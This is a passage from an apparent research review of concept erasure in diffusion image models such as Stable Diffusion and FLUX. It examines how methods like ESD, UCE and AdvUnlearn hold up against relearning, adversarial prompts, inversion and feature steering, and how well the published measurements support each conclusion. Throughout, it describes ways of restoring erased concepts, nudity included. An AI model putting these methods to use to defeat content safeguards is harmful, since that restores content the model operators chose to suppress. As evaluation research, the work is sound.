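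They froze each erased model and trained new LoRA adapters in the attention layers of its denoiser. The training set held 2,000 Van Gogh pictures made by the original model, but with one picture per step, 100 steps can use at most 100 of them. The table gives the percentage of test images in which a classifier did not find the style:

| Method | Before training | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| CeFlune | 99.0% | 0% |
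| AdvUnlearn | 92.0% | 72.5% |
| ESD | 90.0% | between 1.5% and 18.5% |
| ConceptPrune | 74.5% | between 1.5% and 18.5% |
| SPM | 53.5% | between 1.5% and 18.5% |
| UCE | 43.5% | between 1.5% and 18.5% |

CeFlune went from the best result before training to the worst after it. Most of the drop came by step 50, when only 6.5% was left. AdvUnlearn is the clear exception. The original model showed the style in all test images, so AdvUnlearn's KRS here would be about 21, compared with 100 for CeFlune and at least 79 for ESD.

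AdvUnlearn edits the text encoder, but this experiment trained only the denoiser. For the other methods, the new adapters were in the same network as the edit, or in one that directly received the edited network's output. For AdvUnlearn, the adapters could use only the vectors that the edited text encoder produced. The experiment therefore does not show that AdvUnlearn removed Van Gogh while the other methods did not.

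The same paper reports that AdvUnlearn affects only 7.09 million weights when it erases the parachute, or 0.66% of the model, in six linear layers. That is about the size of one block of Stable Diffusion's text encoder, which has four 768 × 768 matrices and two 768 × 3,072 matrices, about 7.08 million weights in total, plus a few thousand other parameters. The denoiser is unchanged, so combining it with the original text encoder would restore the original model. AdvUnlearn's low scores therefore can't measure a loss of the denoiser's ability to draw a parachute.

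Editing the text encoder can slow down training of the denoiser because the denoiser receives a prompt only as the encoder's vectors. If the edited encoder gave "a painting by Van Gogh" and "a painting" exactly the same vectors, no change to the denoiser could make it draw swirling skies for one and not the other. Training could still add the style to every painting or, if the encoder had left a small difference between the vectors, teach the denoiser to use it. All the test prompts in this experiment were for Van Gogh paintings, so painting everything in his style would have counted as successful recovery. Recovery was therefore still possible, and AdvUnlearn's detection rate rose from 8% to 27.5%.

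The same explanation may apply to AdvUnlearn's KRS of 4.08 for the parachute, if MemoRa's adapter is also in the denoiser, where LoRA adapters for Stable Diffusion usually go. This could be checked directly by training AdvUnlearn's text encoder on the same pictures for the same number of steps. The adapter experiment did not include this test, and AdvUnlearn was not among the six erasure methods that Tae and colleagues tested.

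Their results do show that recovery depends heavily on which weights are trained when everything else stays the same. With 500 steps on the ESD model from the previous section, training the whole denoiser brought the detection rate to 33.0% (KRS about 63), training everything except cross-attention brought it to 28.4% (about 54), and training cross-attention alone brought it to 15.8% (about 29). On FLUX, training a narrower set of attention weights cut the rate from 38.3% to 11.2%. The gap between 33.0% and 28.4% could be chance, since each figure comes from one run on 285 images, but the drop for cross-attention alone is much larger.

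Tests that leave all weights unchanged support the same conclusion, though less clearly. The CeFlune paper ran five attacks on each erased model and averaged the results over six concepts. Against AdvUnlearn, three attacks that search for new prompt wordings succeeded in 2%, 3% and 26% of cases. An attack that supplies an altered image succeeded in 62%, and one that optimises the starting noise succeeded in 58%. We would expect this if the denoiser still held the concept and only the text route to it were blocked. But the noise attack starts from inverted photographs of the concept, so some of the concept may enter with the noise. When it started from random noise instead, its success against ESD fell from 95% to 61%. The image and noise attacks also succeeded more often than the prompt searches against ESD, which doesn't change the text encoder, so the pattern is not unique to AdvUnlearn.

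CeFlune was the hardest of nine erasure methods to attack. Attacks on it succeeded 23.7% of the time on average, compared with 30.1% for AdvUnlearn. Yet after 100 steps of training, the Van Gogh concept returned in every image. Resistance to adversarial inputs is evidently a poor predictor of resistance to training.

### Concepts that resisted weaker tests

A low score could also mean that the relearning procedure was weak. Tae and colleagues compared their procedure, Concept Score Relearning (CSR), with ReFLUX, an earlier relearning test for FLUX. The figures are detection rates in percent. EraseAnything is an erasure method designed for FLUX.

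| Erased concept and method, on FLUX | After erasure | ReFLUX | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picasso, ConceptPrune | 10 | 6 | 86 |
| Picasso, EraseAnything | 12 | 16 | 90 |
| Picasso, ESD | 12 | 6 | 44 |
| Van Gogh, EraseAnything | 2 | 24 | 36 |
| Van Gogh, ConceptPrune | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| Nudity, MACE | 2.1 | 2.1 | 58.3 |

Picasso after ConceptPrune and nudity after MACE both return under the newer test, although they would look like clear cases of long-term forgetting if judged by ReFLUX alone. The MACE result on FLUX comes from only part of the method, because the researchers could transfer its least-squares stage to that model but not its adapters. With the complete version of MACE on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the rate rose from 1.8% to 20.0%, while a version of ReFLUX adapted to that model reached 2.1%.

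Van Gogh's style hardly recovered in either test after ConceptPrune, but this is weak evidence that the style is gone. The classifier never ranks Van Gogh first for pictures from the unerased FLUX model, so it may be poor at detecting FLUX's version of his style.

These results undermine the claim that a low score on one test establishes lasting removal, but they do not show that the erased models still had the concepts. CSR takes its training signal from the unerased original model, and a good enough teacher could also teach the concept to a model that had never known it. The procedure also sometimes did more than restore lost behaviour. Unerased FLUX triggered the nudity detector in 19.7% of images, while the relearned MACE model triggered it in 58.3%.

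The gap between the two tests is also smaller when people judge the images. Twenty volunteers rated how strongly the concept had returned in 20 matched comparisons, none of which involved nudity. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 4.62 for CSR and 4.52 for ReFLUX. Automatic detectors had found much larger differences in the same groups of concepts. For everyday things such as cars and dogs erased from FLUX with ESD, a CLIP-based detector recognised the concept in 51% of images after CSR and 23% after ReFLUX. People may therefore have been able to see some concepts that seemed to resist the earlier test.

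### What the detector counts as a return

The detector can change the score even when the images stay the same. Tae and colleagues scored one set of pictures by two rules. The strict rule counts five classes of exposed body part, and the permissive rule adds four more, including armpits and feet. For FLUX with nudity erased by ESD, the rates were:

| Detection rule | Original | After erasure | After relearning | KRS |
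|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 19.7% | 3.5% | 33.3% | 185 |
| Permissive | 51.6% | 23.9% | 48.4% | 89 |

The KRS column applies the usual formula to their rates. The model far exceeded the original under the strict rule but fell slightly short of it under the permissive rule.

Thresholds for styles differ in a similar way. MemoRa counts a picture as a Van Gogh if he is among the classifier's top three guesses, while the adapter experiment accepts the top ten. ESD's KRS for Van Gogh was 14.29 in the MemoRa test and at least 79 in the adapter experiment, so the same method and concept could get either label. The looser threshold may explain part of the gap, but the training pictures, number of steps and test prompts also differed, and we can't separate their effects using the published figures.

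Incomplete erasure also distorts the comparison for methods that seem to recover quickly. After 100 steps of training, UCE looks almost fully recovered, but 56.5% of its images already showed Van Gogh's style before any training, so more than half of the final figure reflects incomplete erasure rather than recovery. Measuring speed instead would not solve the problem, because UCE would need zero steps to reach the point where half the images show the style.

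The original model's score is also uncertain. The adapter paper used a parachute prompt only if the original model had drawn a parachute in five images out of five. In the test, the original model drew one in only 76.5% of images, probably because some prompts had passed by luck. MemoRa selects its prompts in a similar way, so if the original model would score below 100% with fresh starting noise, every KRS is somewhat too low.

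### How fast would a model learn the concept from nothing?

None of these corrections establishes how fast recovery should be if a concept is truly absent. Any generator that can draw clouds, fabric and people should learn parachutes from examples fairly quickly, even if its earlier training data contained none. The natural comparison is with the retrained reference, put through the same relearning as the erased model.

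Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, made this comparison on models small enough to retrain. They used variational autoencoders, which turn a random vector into an image in one pass and take no prompt. One model drew handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and had to forget the digit 1. The other drew celebrity faces from CelebA and had to forget faces labelled male. After unlearning, each model trained for 50 steps on 20 examples of the forgotten class, and so did the reference. The measure is

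$$\Delta=\frac{|p_{50}-p_0|}{|p^{\text{ref}}_{50}-p^{\text{ref}}_0|}$$

where $p_0$ and $p_{50}$ are the shares of generated images that a classifier assigns to the forgotten class before and after the 50 steps. A value of 1 means that the unlearned model changed as much as the reference, and a value above 1 means that it changed more.

UNO trains on the retained data while pushing its gradient towards a right angle with the gradient for the forgotten data. Gradient surgery also trains on the retained data, but first removes the part of each update that lies along the forgotten data's gradient. UNO-S alternates between the two. Gradient ascent simply makes the model worse at the forgotten data, and ascent-descent alternates that with ordinary training on the rest. The table includes FID because some of these methods wrecked the digit model, whose FID was 20.7 before unlearning:

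| Method | FID, MNIST | $\Delta$, MNIST | $\Delta$, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 612.3 | 0.000 | – |
| Ascent-descent | 266.9 | 0.315 | – |
| Earlier feature unlearning | 25.1 | 0.261 | 1.443 |
| UNO | 21.8 | 0.270 | 1.357 |
| UNO-S | 21.8 | 0.288 | 1.529 |
| Gradient surgery | 23.0 | 0.288 | 1.329 |
| Retrained reference | – | 1 | 1 |

On CelebA, gradient ascent and ascent-descent produced blank white images and have no score. Mandal and Gottwald conclude that the face models still encoded the forgotten class, since they regained it faster than a model never trained on it. They read the slower recovery on MNIST as a sign that those models had really forgotten the digit 1.

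The conclusion about the faces is the better supported of the two, although it is based on one run per method and 128 generated images per measurement. To three decimals, all the MNIST ratios are multiples of 1/111 and all the CelebA ratios are multiples of 1/70, so the reference most likely gained 111 images of ones and 70 images of men. The unlearned face models gained between 93 and 107 images of men. Random variation in the 128 generated images is unlikely to explain this gap, but a different set of 20 training faces might have changed it.

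The same counts make the MNIST result look less like resistance. The unlearned models with good image quality gained between 29 and 32 ones, or roughly a quarter of their output, while about 11% of MNIST images are ones. A model that draws ones twice as often as they occur in its original data has relearned them, and the KRS formula would put it above 100. It counts as resistant only because the retrained reference drew ones almost exclusively. Scoring the same training run against the original model and against the retrained reference can therefore lead to opposite conclusions.

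Reading slow recovery as absence has a more basic problem. If the retrained reference defines absence, a model that lacks the concept should recover at the reference's speed, with $\Delta$ close to 1. A value of 0.27 departs from that standard, just as 1.5 does. Something in the unlearned model made it learn ones more slowly than the reference did.

General damage to the model may explain slow recovery in some cases. Gradient ascent scored a perfect 0.000, but its FID of 612.3 shows that the model could no longer draw any recognisable digits. Damage does not explain slow recovery in the models with an FID between 21.8 and 25.1, which still drew the other digits well. In these models, it is more likely that unlearning left an obstruction that a model trained without the digit 1 never had.

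The invented ESD example from earlier shows how this can happen. Erasure moved the prediction for "parachute" from 0.50 to −0.10, while a model never trained on the word would predict about 0.20, the figure for an empty prompt. To reach 0.50, the untrained model has to move by 0.30 and the erased model by 0.60, twice as far, even though the erased model may not have forgotten anything. But the speed of learning doesn't depend on distance alone, and in practice models erased with ESD often recover the concept quickly.

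An obstruction can also hide leftover knowledge. If that knowledge speeds up relearning and the obstruction slows it down, the two effects may cancel and give a $\Delta$ near 1, as we would expect if the concept were gone.

A control could distinguish general damage from an obstruction aimed at one concept. After erasing the digit 1 from the model, researchers could train it on a symbol that neither it nor the reference has seen, such as a Greek letter. If it also learns the letter slowly, the erasure made it worse at learning in general. If it learns the letter at a normal speed and only the digit 1 slowly, its weights must treat the digit differently from other unfamiliar shapes, which would be impossible if they held no trace of it.

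## Why do some concepts return quickly?

The usual explanation is that erasure often breaks the link between the prompt and the concept but leaves the model able to draw the concept. Relearning then only has to repair the link, which should take far less training than learning to draw the concept from scratch. There is much more evidence on whether the ability to draw the concept survives erasure than on whether it makes relearning fast.

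### Two ways to stop drawing parachutes

Bayes' rule splits the distribution of images for a prompt into two factors:

$$p(x\mid c)\propto p(x)\,p(c\mid x)$$

The factor $p(x)$ is the probability of an image under an empty prompt, and $p(c\mid x)$ is how strongly the model associates that image with the word $c$. An erasure method can stop the word "parachute" from producing parachutes by lowering either factor for parachute images.

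Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of a model's images under an empty prompt show parachutes. The link $p(c\mid x)$ is 0.9 for those images and 0.001 for all others. Given the word, the share of parachutes is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.00099), or about 90%. Two quite different edits can reduce this share to 0.1%:

| Model | Parachutes under an empty prompt | Link for parachute pictures | Parachutes given the word |
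|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 in 100 | 0.9 | 90% |
| Link weakened | 1 in 100 | 0.0001 | 0.1% |
| Pictures made rare | 1 in 900,000 | 0.9 | 0.1% |

The two edited models look the same in a prompt test, but restoring the concept requires different training in each. One model still produces the pictures, so training has to reconnect a word to them, while in the other it has to make a whole family of pictures likely again.

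A real diffusion model uses the same weights to compute the empty-prompt prediction, which corresponds to $p(x)$, and the change that the word causes, which corresponds to $p(c\mid x)$. An edit aimed at one factor can therefore alter the other.

UCE shows how small the broken link can be. Take its least-squares objective with a single erased vector $c$, a destination $c^*$ and preserved vectors $c_j$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

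$$W-W_0=W_0(c^*-c)\,c^TM^{-1},\qquad M=cc^T+\sum_j c_jc_j^T$$

provided that $M$ is invertible. The right-hand side is a column vector times a row vector, so the whole edit to each matrix has rank one. A rank-4 LoRA adapter in the same layers, like the ones used for relearning, has room for the exact reverse of this edit. Training on pictures need not find that reverse, however. UCE's Knowledge Recovery Score (KRS) for nudity was only 18.92, so a small repair isn't always a quick one.

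### Which factor did each method change?

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* distinguishes "guidance-based avoidance", which weakens the link between a concept's name and its images, from "destruction-based removal", which makes the images themselves less probable. Lu and colleagues used seven methods to erase ten objects and three painters' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tried to generate each concept by means other than its name. These attempts should succeed after avoidance but fail after destruction.

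UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u are three of the seven erasure methods. RECE repeats a UCE-like edit, each time removing text vectors that still produce the concept. Gradient ascent makes the model worse at predicting the noise in pictures of the concept. Task Vector fine-tunes a copy of the model to generate the concept more readily, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for adversarial prompts and fine-tunes the model against them.

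Textual inversion, one of the probes, leaves the weights unchanged and optimises a new word vector until the erased model reproduces sample pictures of the concept. UnlearnDiffAtk searches for prompt wordings instead. In diffusion completion, the original model carries out the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model finishes the picture. Lu and colleagues credit *Unlearning or Concealment?* (Sharma, Sarkar and colleagues, 2024) with exploring this idea earlier. The noise probe adds extra random noise after every step so that the sampler explores more widely than usual.

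The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier found the erased concept. The last column is the accuracy on unrelated concepts, where a higher figure means less collateral damage:

| Method | Plain prompt | Textual inversion | Prompt search | Completion after 5 steps | Completion after 10 steps | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
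| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

UCE and both versions of ESD behave like avoidance under every probe in the table, while gradient ascent behaves like destruction. The others are harder to classify. RECE withstands the prompt search fairly well but not textual inversion or completion, and STEREO's erasure looks thorough until the original model runs 10 steps instead of 5.

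Repeated tries alone could explain the noise result for UCE. Lu and colleagues tried seven noise strengths and kept the image that CLIP matched best to the concept. If these were seven independent tries, UCE's plain-prompt rate of 4.4% would give at least one success about 27% of the time, more than the 21.9% they observed. For ESD-u, the same calculation gives about 7%, well below the observed 27.7%, so the extra noise probably did help recover the concept.

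The inpainting probe masks the middle of a picture of the concept and has the erased model fill it in. Classifier accuracy is nearly useless because the classifier's input includes the unmasked border, and even the gradient ascent model scores 61.7%. The CLIP score inside the mask is more informative. It is 29.5 for the original model, 26.9 for UCE, 25.9 for Task Vector, 24.8 for gradient ascent, 23.9 for ESD-u and 22.7 for STEREO. Task Vector can still fill in a recognisable *Starry Night*, although textual inversion hardly ever recovers the erased concepts from it. ESD-u scores below gradient ascent, the opposite of the order expected from the two categories.

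Lu and colleagues also examine how the images change as the erasure gets stronger. With gradient ascent and Task Vector, the images move steadily away from the original concept and often settle on one replacement. With ESD, they change more abruptly and become varied, much like images from an empty prompt. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that avoidance could also produce a consistent replacement, so they treat this test only as supporting evidence.

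The NeurIPS 2025 version of the paper adds the probe that fits Bayes' rule most closely. Lu and colleagues describe training a small classifier to recognise the concept in noisy latents, then using its gradient to push the latent towards the concept at each denoising step. The classifier stands in for the model's own $p(c\mid x)$, while the erased model still supplies $p(x)$. A third-party summary of the paper gives recovery rates of 47.8% for ESD-x, 45.6% for UCE, 30.2% for Task Vector, 5.8% for STEREO and 3.7% for gradient ascent. If those figures are right, Task Vector left more of the concept in place than textual inversion suggested.

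Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance, an idea they also set out in a workshop paper, *Where Do Erased Concepts Go in Diffusion Models?* The results for UCE and ESD support this well. The evidence for the destruction category is weaker, because the three methods that resist most probes also do the most damage to unrelated concepts. Models erased with these methods may fail to draw parachutes under probing because they draw everything worse, rather than because the concept was destroyed.

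### How much of the concept does the probe supply?

Researchers developed textual inversion to teach a generator a new object, such as somebody's own toy, from a few photographs. It can therefore work for an object that the model has never encountered. It brings back the erased concept in 71.2% of images after UCE, but some of that success may come from the optimised word vector.

Testing a model retrained without the concept would settle whether recovery depends on knowledge left in the erased model. If textual inversion produced parachutes in a model trained without any, its success on an erased model would be little evidence of stored knowledge. Lu and colleagues use the unedited model as their control, which scores 78% in the completion test, for example. This shows how high a score can go, but not how high it would go without any stored knowledge of the concept.

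Comparing erased models with each other partly avoids this problem, because the probe works from the same kind of information each time. If two models preserve unrelated concepts equally well, a gap in recovery between them should reflect what erasure did to the concept. ESD-x and ESD-u score almost the same on unrelated concepts (71.3% and 70.4%), but textual inversion recovers the erased concept in 65.9% of images for ESD-x and 31.8% for ESD-u. This gap is consistent with features affecting recovery, since ESD-x changes only cross-attention and ESD-u changes the rest of the denoiser.

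Methods that edit only cross-attention are unlikely to remove the features themselves, because the convolutional layers that turn a rough shape into fabric and cords keep exactly the same weights. The probes provide further evidence that these layers can still produce such details even when the usual prompt no longer makes them do so.

*M-ErasureBench* (2025) tests erased models with text, learned word vectors, and inverted latents. With access to the weights, the latter two reproduce erased concepts more than 90% of the time. This rate measures how easily someone with the model can recover the concept, but it has the same ambiguity, because both inputs are made from pictures of the concept.

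Generating images with an empty prompt and counting the parachutes avoids the problem, because it estimates $p(x)$ without supplying anything. It would take many images, though, because a general image generator probably draws a parachute much less often than the 1 in 100 of the invented example. If the rate were 1 in 100,000, even the original model would need to generate about 300,000 images to produce three parachutes.

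### Seeds that lead back to an erased picture

Rusanovsky and colleagues used inversion to find likely seeds for pictures of the erased concepts, and they found them with all nine erasure methods. A seed gives the model more information than any of these probes, because it has 16,384 entries, as many as the compressed picture that the model reconstructs from it.

The paper's supplement includes the unerased model as a control. These are its results for the parachute, where a higher PSNR means a closer reconstruction and a higher relative distance means that the seeds are less likely than those of everyday photographs:

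| Model | Parachute detected | PSNR | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | 32.47 | 2.17 |
| ESD | 98% | 32.47 | 2.43 |
| SH | 94% | 32.48 | 2.22 |
| AdvUnlearn | 96% | 32.29 | 2.15 |
| SalUn | 96% | 32.50 | 1.77 |

The main paper gives 2.49 for ESD, but the difference doesn't affect the argument. The erased models score almost the same as the original. Either erasure barely reduced their ability to draw parachutes, or the test can't detect the loss.

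The nudity results point to the second explanation. Rusanovsky and colleagues report a PSNR of 34.21 for the original model, 34.13 for ED and 34.32 for SH. Polowczyk and colleagues tested ED and SH models that are probably the same ones, and these had by far the worst FIDs. If they are the same, models that can hardly generate an ordinary scene reconstructed the pictures about as accurately as the original model did, so good reconstruction is weak evidence of what a model can generate.

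The relative distance has a related weakness. It divides the distance from random noise for the erased concept by the same distance for everyday photographs, and general damage to the model raises both. For ED, the distance for everyday photographs is about 14 times as large as in the original model. The ratio falls from 1.37 in the original to 0.54, which would make the badly damaged model appear to have kept nudity better than the original.

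Rusanovsky and colleagues checked whether inversion can reproduce any image well. They cut a photograph of a church into small patches, shuffled them, and inverted the result with a model from which churches had been erased. The model reproduced the scrambled image at only 15 decibels, and the seed was less likely than the one for the intact photograph. So inversion does not reproduce every image well. But a scrambled church is unlike any natural photograph, and the erased model may handle natural photographs of unfamiliar things much better. A closer control would use pictures of an object designed after the model was trained.

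In the same study, Rusanovsky and colleagues started from different unrelated photographs and recovered 1,000 seeds that all led an ESD model back to one picture of a garbage truck, a concept that had been erased from the model. The seeds were far apart, with an average cosine distance of 0.71. They take this as a sign that even one picture may be very difficult to remove.

But the seeds are much more alike than random ones would be. In 16,384 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two independent noise vectors is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1/128, or about 0.008. A distance of 0.71 is a similarity of 0.29, 37 standard deviations above 0. We would expect this similarity if every seed carried some trace of the truck picture. A thousand such seeds show that many seeds can produce the picture, but not that the sampler would ever draw one by chance.

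### Adding one direction inside the network

*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a less resource-intensive probe based on sparse autoencoders. These networks rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Individual features often respond to something recognisable, such as fur or wheels.

To test a model from which "cat" has been erased, Shi and colleagues write pairs of prompts that describe the same scene, one with a cat and one with a dog. They keep only the cases in which the original model draws the cat and the erased model doesn't. The autoencoder learns its dictionary from the original model alone. They then use it to find features that respond to "cat" in the original model and respond less after erasure. They combine a few dozen of these features, at their strengths in the original model, into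 the direction they put back.

At each chosen block of the denoiser, the intervention comes down to adding a fixed vector to the activations:

$$h'=h+\alpha\,\sigma\odot(W_d\,\pi)$$

Here $\pi$ lists the selected features and their strengths, $W_d$ is the dictionary, $\sigma$ restores the scale of the activations, $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\alpha$ sets the overall strength. The vector is the same for every prompt, random seed, denoising step and position in the image. Shi and colleagues choose $\alpha$ on one group of scenes and test on others.

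The study covers six erasure methods and 13 concepts. This selection gives the percentage of test images in which a detector found the concept:

| Erased concept | ESD-x | UCE | MACE | ESD-u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Truck | 96 | 62 | 34 | 79 |
| Fire hydrant | 69 | 92 | 56 | 18 |
| Cat | 74 | 76 | 62 | 10 |
| Nudity | 71 | 59 | 77 | 48 |
| Seurat's style | 94 | 78 | 91 | 55 |
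| Van Gogh's style | 12 | 15 | – | 0 |
| Monet's style | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As a control, Shi and colleagues applied the same strengths to an equal number of randomly chosen features. The control never exceeded 8% in this table, so the cats did not return just because something disturbed the network. The evidence was weaker for bicycles erased by another method, SDErasure, where the chosen features gave 81% and the random ones 44%.

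This is the best evidence that usable features survive. A vector that is identical at every point in the image can't specify where a bicycle's wheels go or how a cat sits on a particular sofa, so those details must come from the edited model's own weights. The average over the four objects is 85% for ESD-x, about 83% for UCE, 63% for MACE and 52% for ESD-u. ESD-u resists recovery better than ESD-x and UCE, as it did under textual inversion.

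The evidence is still limited because the direction comes from the original model, and Shi and colleagues say that the edited model might be using it to build the concept. Some of their images contain only textures or parts of the concept, which a detector can count as a success. They also tried two ways of choosing the blocks for each case and reported whichever did better in the test, so the rates are somewhat optimistic.

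The random features don't rule out the possibility that the direction itself supplies the information needed to draw the cat. Even the retrained reference would be a poor control for this. Its training would arrange its internal features differently, so a direction from the original model might not represent a cat in the retrained one, whether or not that model could draw cats.

The low rates for Van Gogh and Monet can't show that those styles are gone either. Shi and colleagues say such a result applies only to the direction and strength they tested. The detector also recognised Monet in only 47% of the original model's images.

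### From surviving features to fast relearning

If a fixed vector can make the model generate bicycles again, relearning may only require a similar shift whenever the prompt contains the word "bicycle". A small adapter could produce that shift without learning anything about spokes or handlebars. Features that survive erasure would also help explain why concepts sometimes return after training on other data.

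ESD may even leave the model with enough information to undo the edit. In the earlier invented example, the erased model predicted −0.10 for "parachute" and 0.20 for an empty prompt, so the word contributed −0.30. Flipping the sign of that contribution and adding it to the empty-prompt prediction gives 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50, the original model's prediction. In this ideal case, recovering the concept requires no pictures of parachutes.

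*Erased or Dormant?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) tests whether erasure can be reversed through small changes to the weights. Its Gradient-Guided Probe restores suppressed behaviour by reversing gradient signals. Shi and colleagues describe its other probe as few-shot personalisation, which means training on a few pictures of the concept. Personalisation can teach a model something new, so a reversal that uses no pictures, as in the ESD example, would be better evidence that the information was already there. Both are forms of relearning, however, so a quick result still needs a comparison with a model that never had the concept.

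The *UNO* experiment on faces comes closest to that comparison. Its unlearned models regained the erased class faster than the retrained reference did. These models take no prompt, so their quick recovery can't be due to a repaired link between a word and a picture. Leftover features seem to speed up relearning even without such a link.

Even when a concept's features survive erasure, the concept returns quickly only if training can update the damaged part of the model or easily compensate for it. AdvUnlearn, for example, leaves the denoiser intact, yet training the denoiser alone brought Van Gogh's style back only slowly.

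The probes don't reliably predict relearning speed either, as the quick return of Van Gogh's style after erasure by CeFlune showed. Testing the explanation properly would require running these probes and measuring full relearning curves on the same models. The overlap so far is small, and the MemoRa tests don't include gradient ascent, Task Vector or STEREO, the methods that came closest to destroying concepts in the study by Lu and colleagues.

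### Does a theorem guarantee recovery?

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LURE*, argue mathematically that fine-tuning can recover erased concepts. They define a function that measures how badly the model's prediction matches the concept:

$$\mathcal F(c,\theta,z)=-\mathbb E\left[\log p_\phi(c\mid\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c))\right]$$

Here $p_\phi$ is the probability of the concept given the predicted noise, $\theta$ stands for the weights and $z$ for the latent. A value near 0 is a good match. The theorem assumes that the original model, with weights $\theta_0$, has a value near 0 and that the erased model, with weights $\theta_e$, has a higher one. It also assumes that the network's output changes smoothly with its weights, and that the matrices of second derivatives of $\mathcal F$, called Hessians, are invertible. The weight change that restores the concept is then

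$$\delta_\theta=H_\theta^{-1}\left[\nabla_\theta\mathcal F(c,\theta_0,z_0)-\nabla_\theta\mathcal F(c,\theta_e,z_e)\right]$$

The implicit function theorem, which describes how the solution of an equation moves when its parameters change, gives the matching shift in the latent.

Suppose a model has one weight and, ignoring the latent, $\mathcal F=\tfrac12k(\theta-\theta_0)^2$. The slope is 0 at the original weight $\theta_0$ and $k(\theta_e-\theta_0)$ at the erased weight $\theta_e$, and the second derivative is $k$. The formula then gives $\delta_\theta=\theta_0-\theta_e$, which restores the original weight. With more weights, the formula approximately restores the original weights as long as the Hessian changes little between the two models.

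We don't need a theorem to show that such a change exists. Subtracting the erased model's weights from the original weights gives a difference that, when added to the erased model, restores the original. This also works for a model trained without parachutes, or one with random weights, if it has the same architecture. The result therefore can't show that an erased model has retained anything.

The implicit function theorem's assumptions are also hard to satisfy. The theorem requires the Hessian to have an inverse. Cross-attention scores depend on the product of queries and keys, so doubling the matrix that produces the keys and halving the one that produces the queries leaves the output unchanged. Since $\mathcal F$ can't go below 0, a model with $\mathcal F = 0$ is at a minimum. A direction that leaves the output unchanged gives the Hessian an eigenvalue of 0 there, so the Hessian has no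 inverse. The theorem also only holds near a given point, and the erased model may be too far from the original for it to apply.

Even if all its assumptions hold, the theorem covers only whether recovery is possible. It doesn't include the learning rate, the number of steps or the number of training pictures. Speed depends on how sharply the loss curves in the directions the weights have to move. In the one-weight model, each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining distance by $1-\eta k$, where $\eta$ is now the learning rate. With $\eta=0.1$ and $k=1$, about 0.5% of the distance is left after 50 steps. With $k=0.01$, about 95% is left. Both cases have an invertible Hessian and recover eventually, but if we stopped a relearning test after 50 steps, we would classify the first as short-term forgetting and the second as long-term.

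## How does the learned distribution change when recovery is slow?

The speed of relearning depends on the shape of the loss around the erased model, which is hard to measure in a network with hundreds of millions of weights. The pictures the model makes are easier to study, and how quickly a concept returns may be related to how erasure changed them.

### Two versions of the manifold hypothesis

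A random arrangement of pixels almost always looks like static. Natural-looking images occupy only a thin region of image space, called the data manifold. After parachutes have been erased from a model, the prompt "parachute" might produce a smear of colour, which lies off the manifold, or a convincing hot-air balloon, which lies on the manifold but away from images of parachutes.

In the first version of their paper, Polowczyk and colleagues linked short-term forgetting to leaving the manifold of natural images and long-term forgetting to moving along it. The idea has some appeal because training on real pictures pushes a model that draws smears instead of parachutes back towards natural images, and parachutes may return in the process. A model that draws good balloons instead doesn't need this correction, since its pictures already look natural.

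The second version, from November 2025, instead describes short-term forgetting as a form of suppression, in which the model either drifts slightly off the manifold or stays on it with access to the concept blocked. In long-term forgetting, the concept moves to "a different semantic region" while the model stays close to the manifold, a change the paper also calls adversarial overwriting. But the paper also counts the ED model with nudity erased as a long-term case, while describing that model as far from the original manifold and its images as degraded.

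### Testing both versions on the FID figures

The MemoRa results for nudity and the three objects cover 30 erased models, none of which has a Knowledge Recovery Score (KRS) between 21 and 41. The models with low scores fall into two groups based on their FID on everyday captions before relearning. The original model's FID is 17.0.

| Group | Erased models | FID | KRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered (16) | FMN and ESD on everything; SPM except the garbage truck; SalUn on the objects; ED on the parachute and church | 16.1 to 24.9 | 41 to 92 |
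| Resisted, with heavy damage (6) | SH on everything; ED and SalUn on nudity | 33.5 to 233 | 0 to 8 |
| Resisted, with little damage (8) | AdvUnlearn on everything; UCE and MACE on nudity; SPM and ED on the garbage truck | 16.8 to 19.2 | 4 to 21 |

The lower edge of the recovered group is FMN on nudity, which hardly erased anything, but without it the gap would be even wider.

This evidence contradicts the first version of the hypothesis. It predicts that models that resist recovery should produce good images, but six of the 14 produce the worst images in the study. It also predicts that models that recover should have left the manifold, but FMN and SPM recovered with FIDs of at most 17.5. Its best support comes from comparing ESD with AdvUnlearn on the three objects, where ESD has the higher FID (21.1 to 24.9, against 17.8 to 18.1) and recovers far more. But for nudity, ESD still recovers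 more even though its FID is slightly lower than AdvUnlearn's (18.1 against 19.2).

The second version is harder to refute because almost any result would fit it. A model near the manifold may be suppressing the concept or may have relocated it, so an FID of 18 is consistent with either. Testing the hypothesis requires a way to recognise relocation without already knowing how fast the concept came back.

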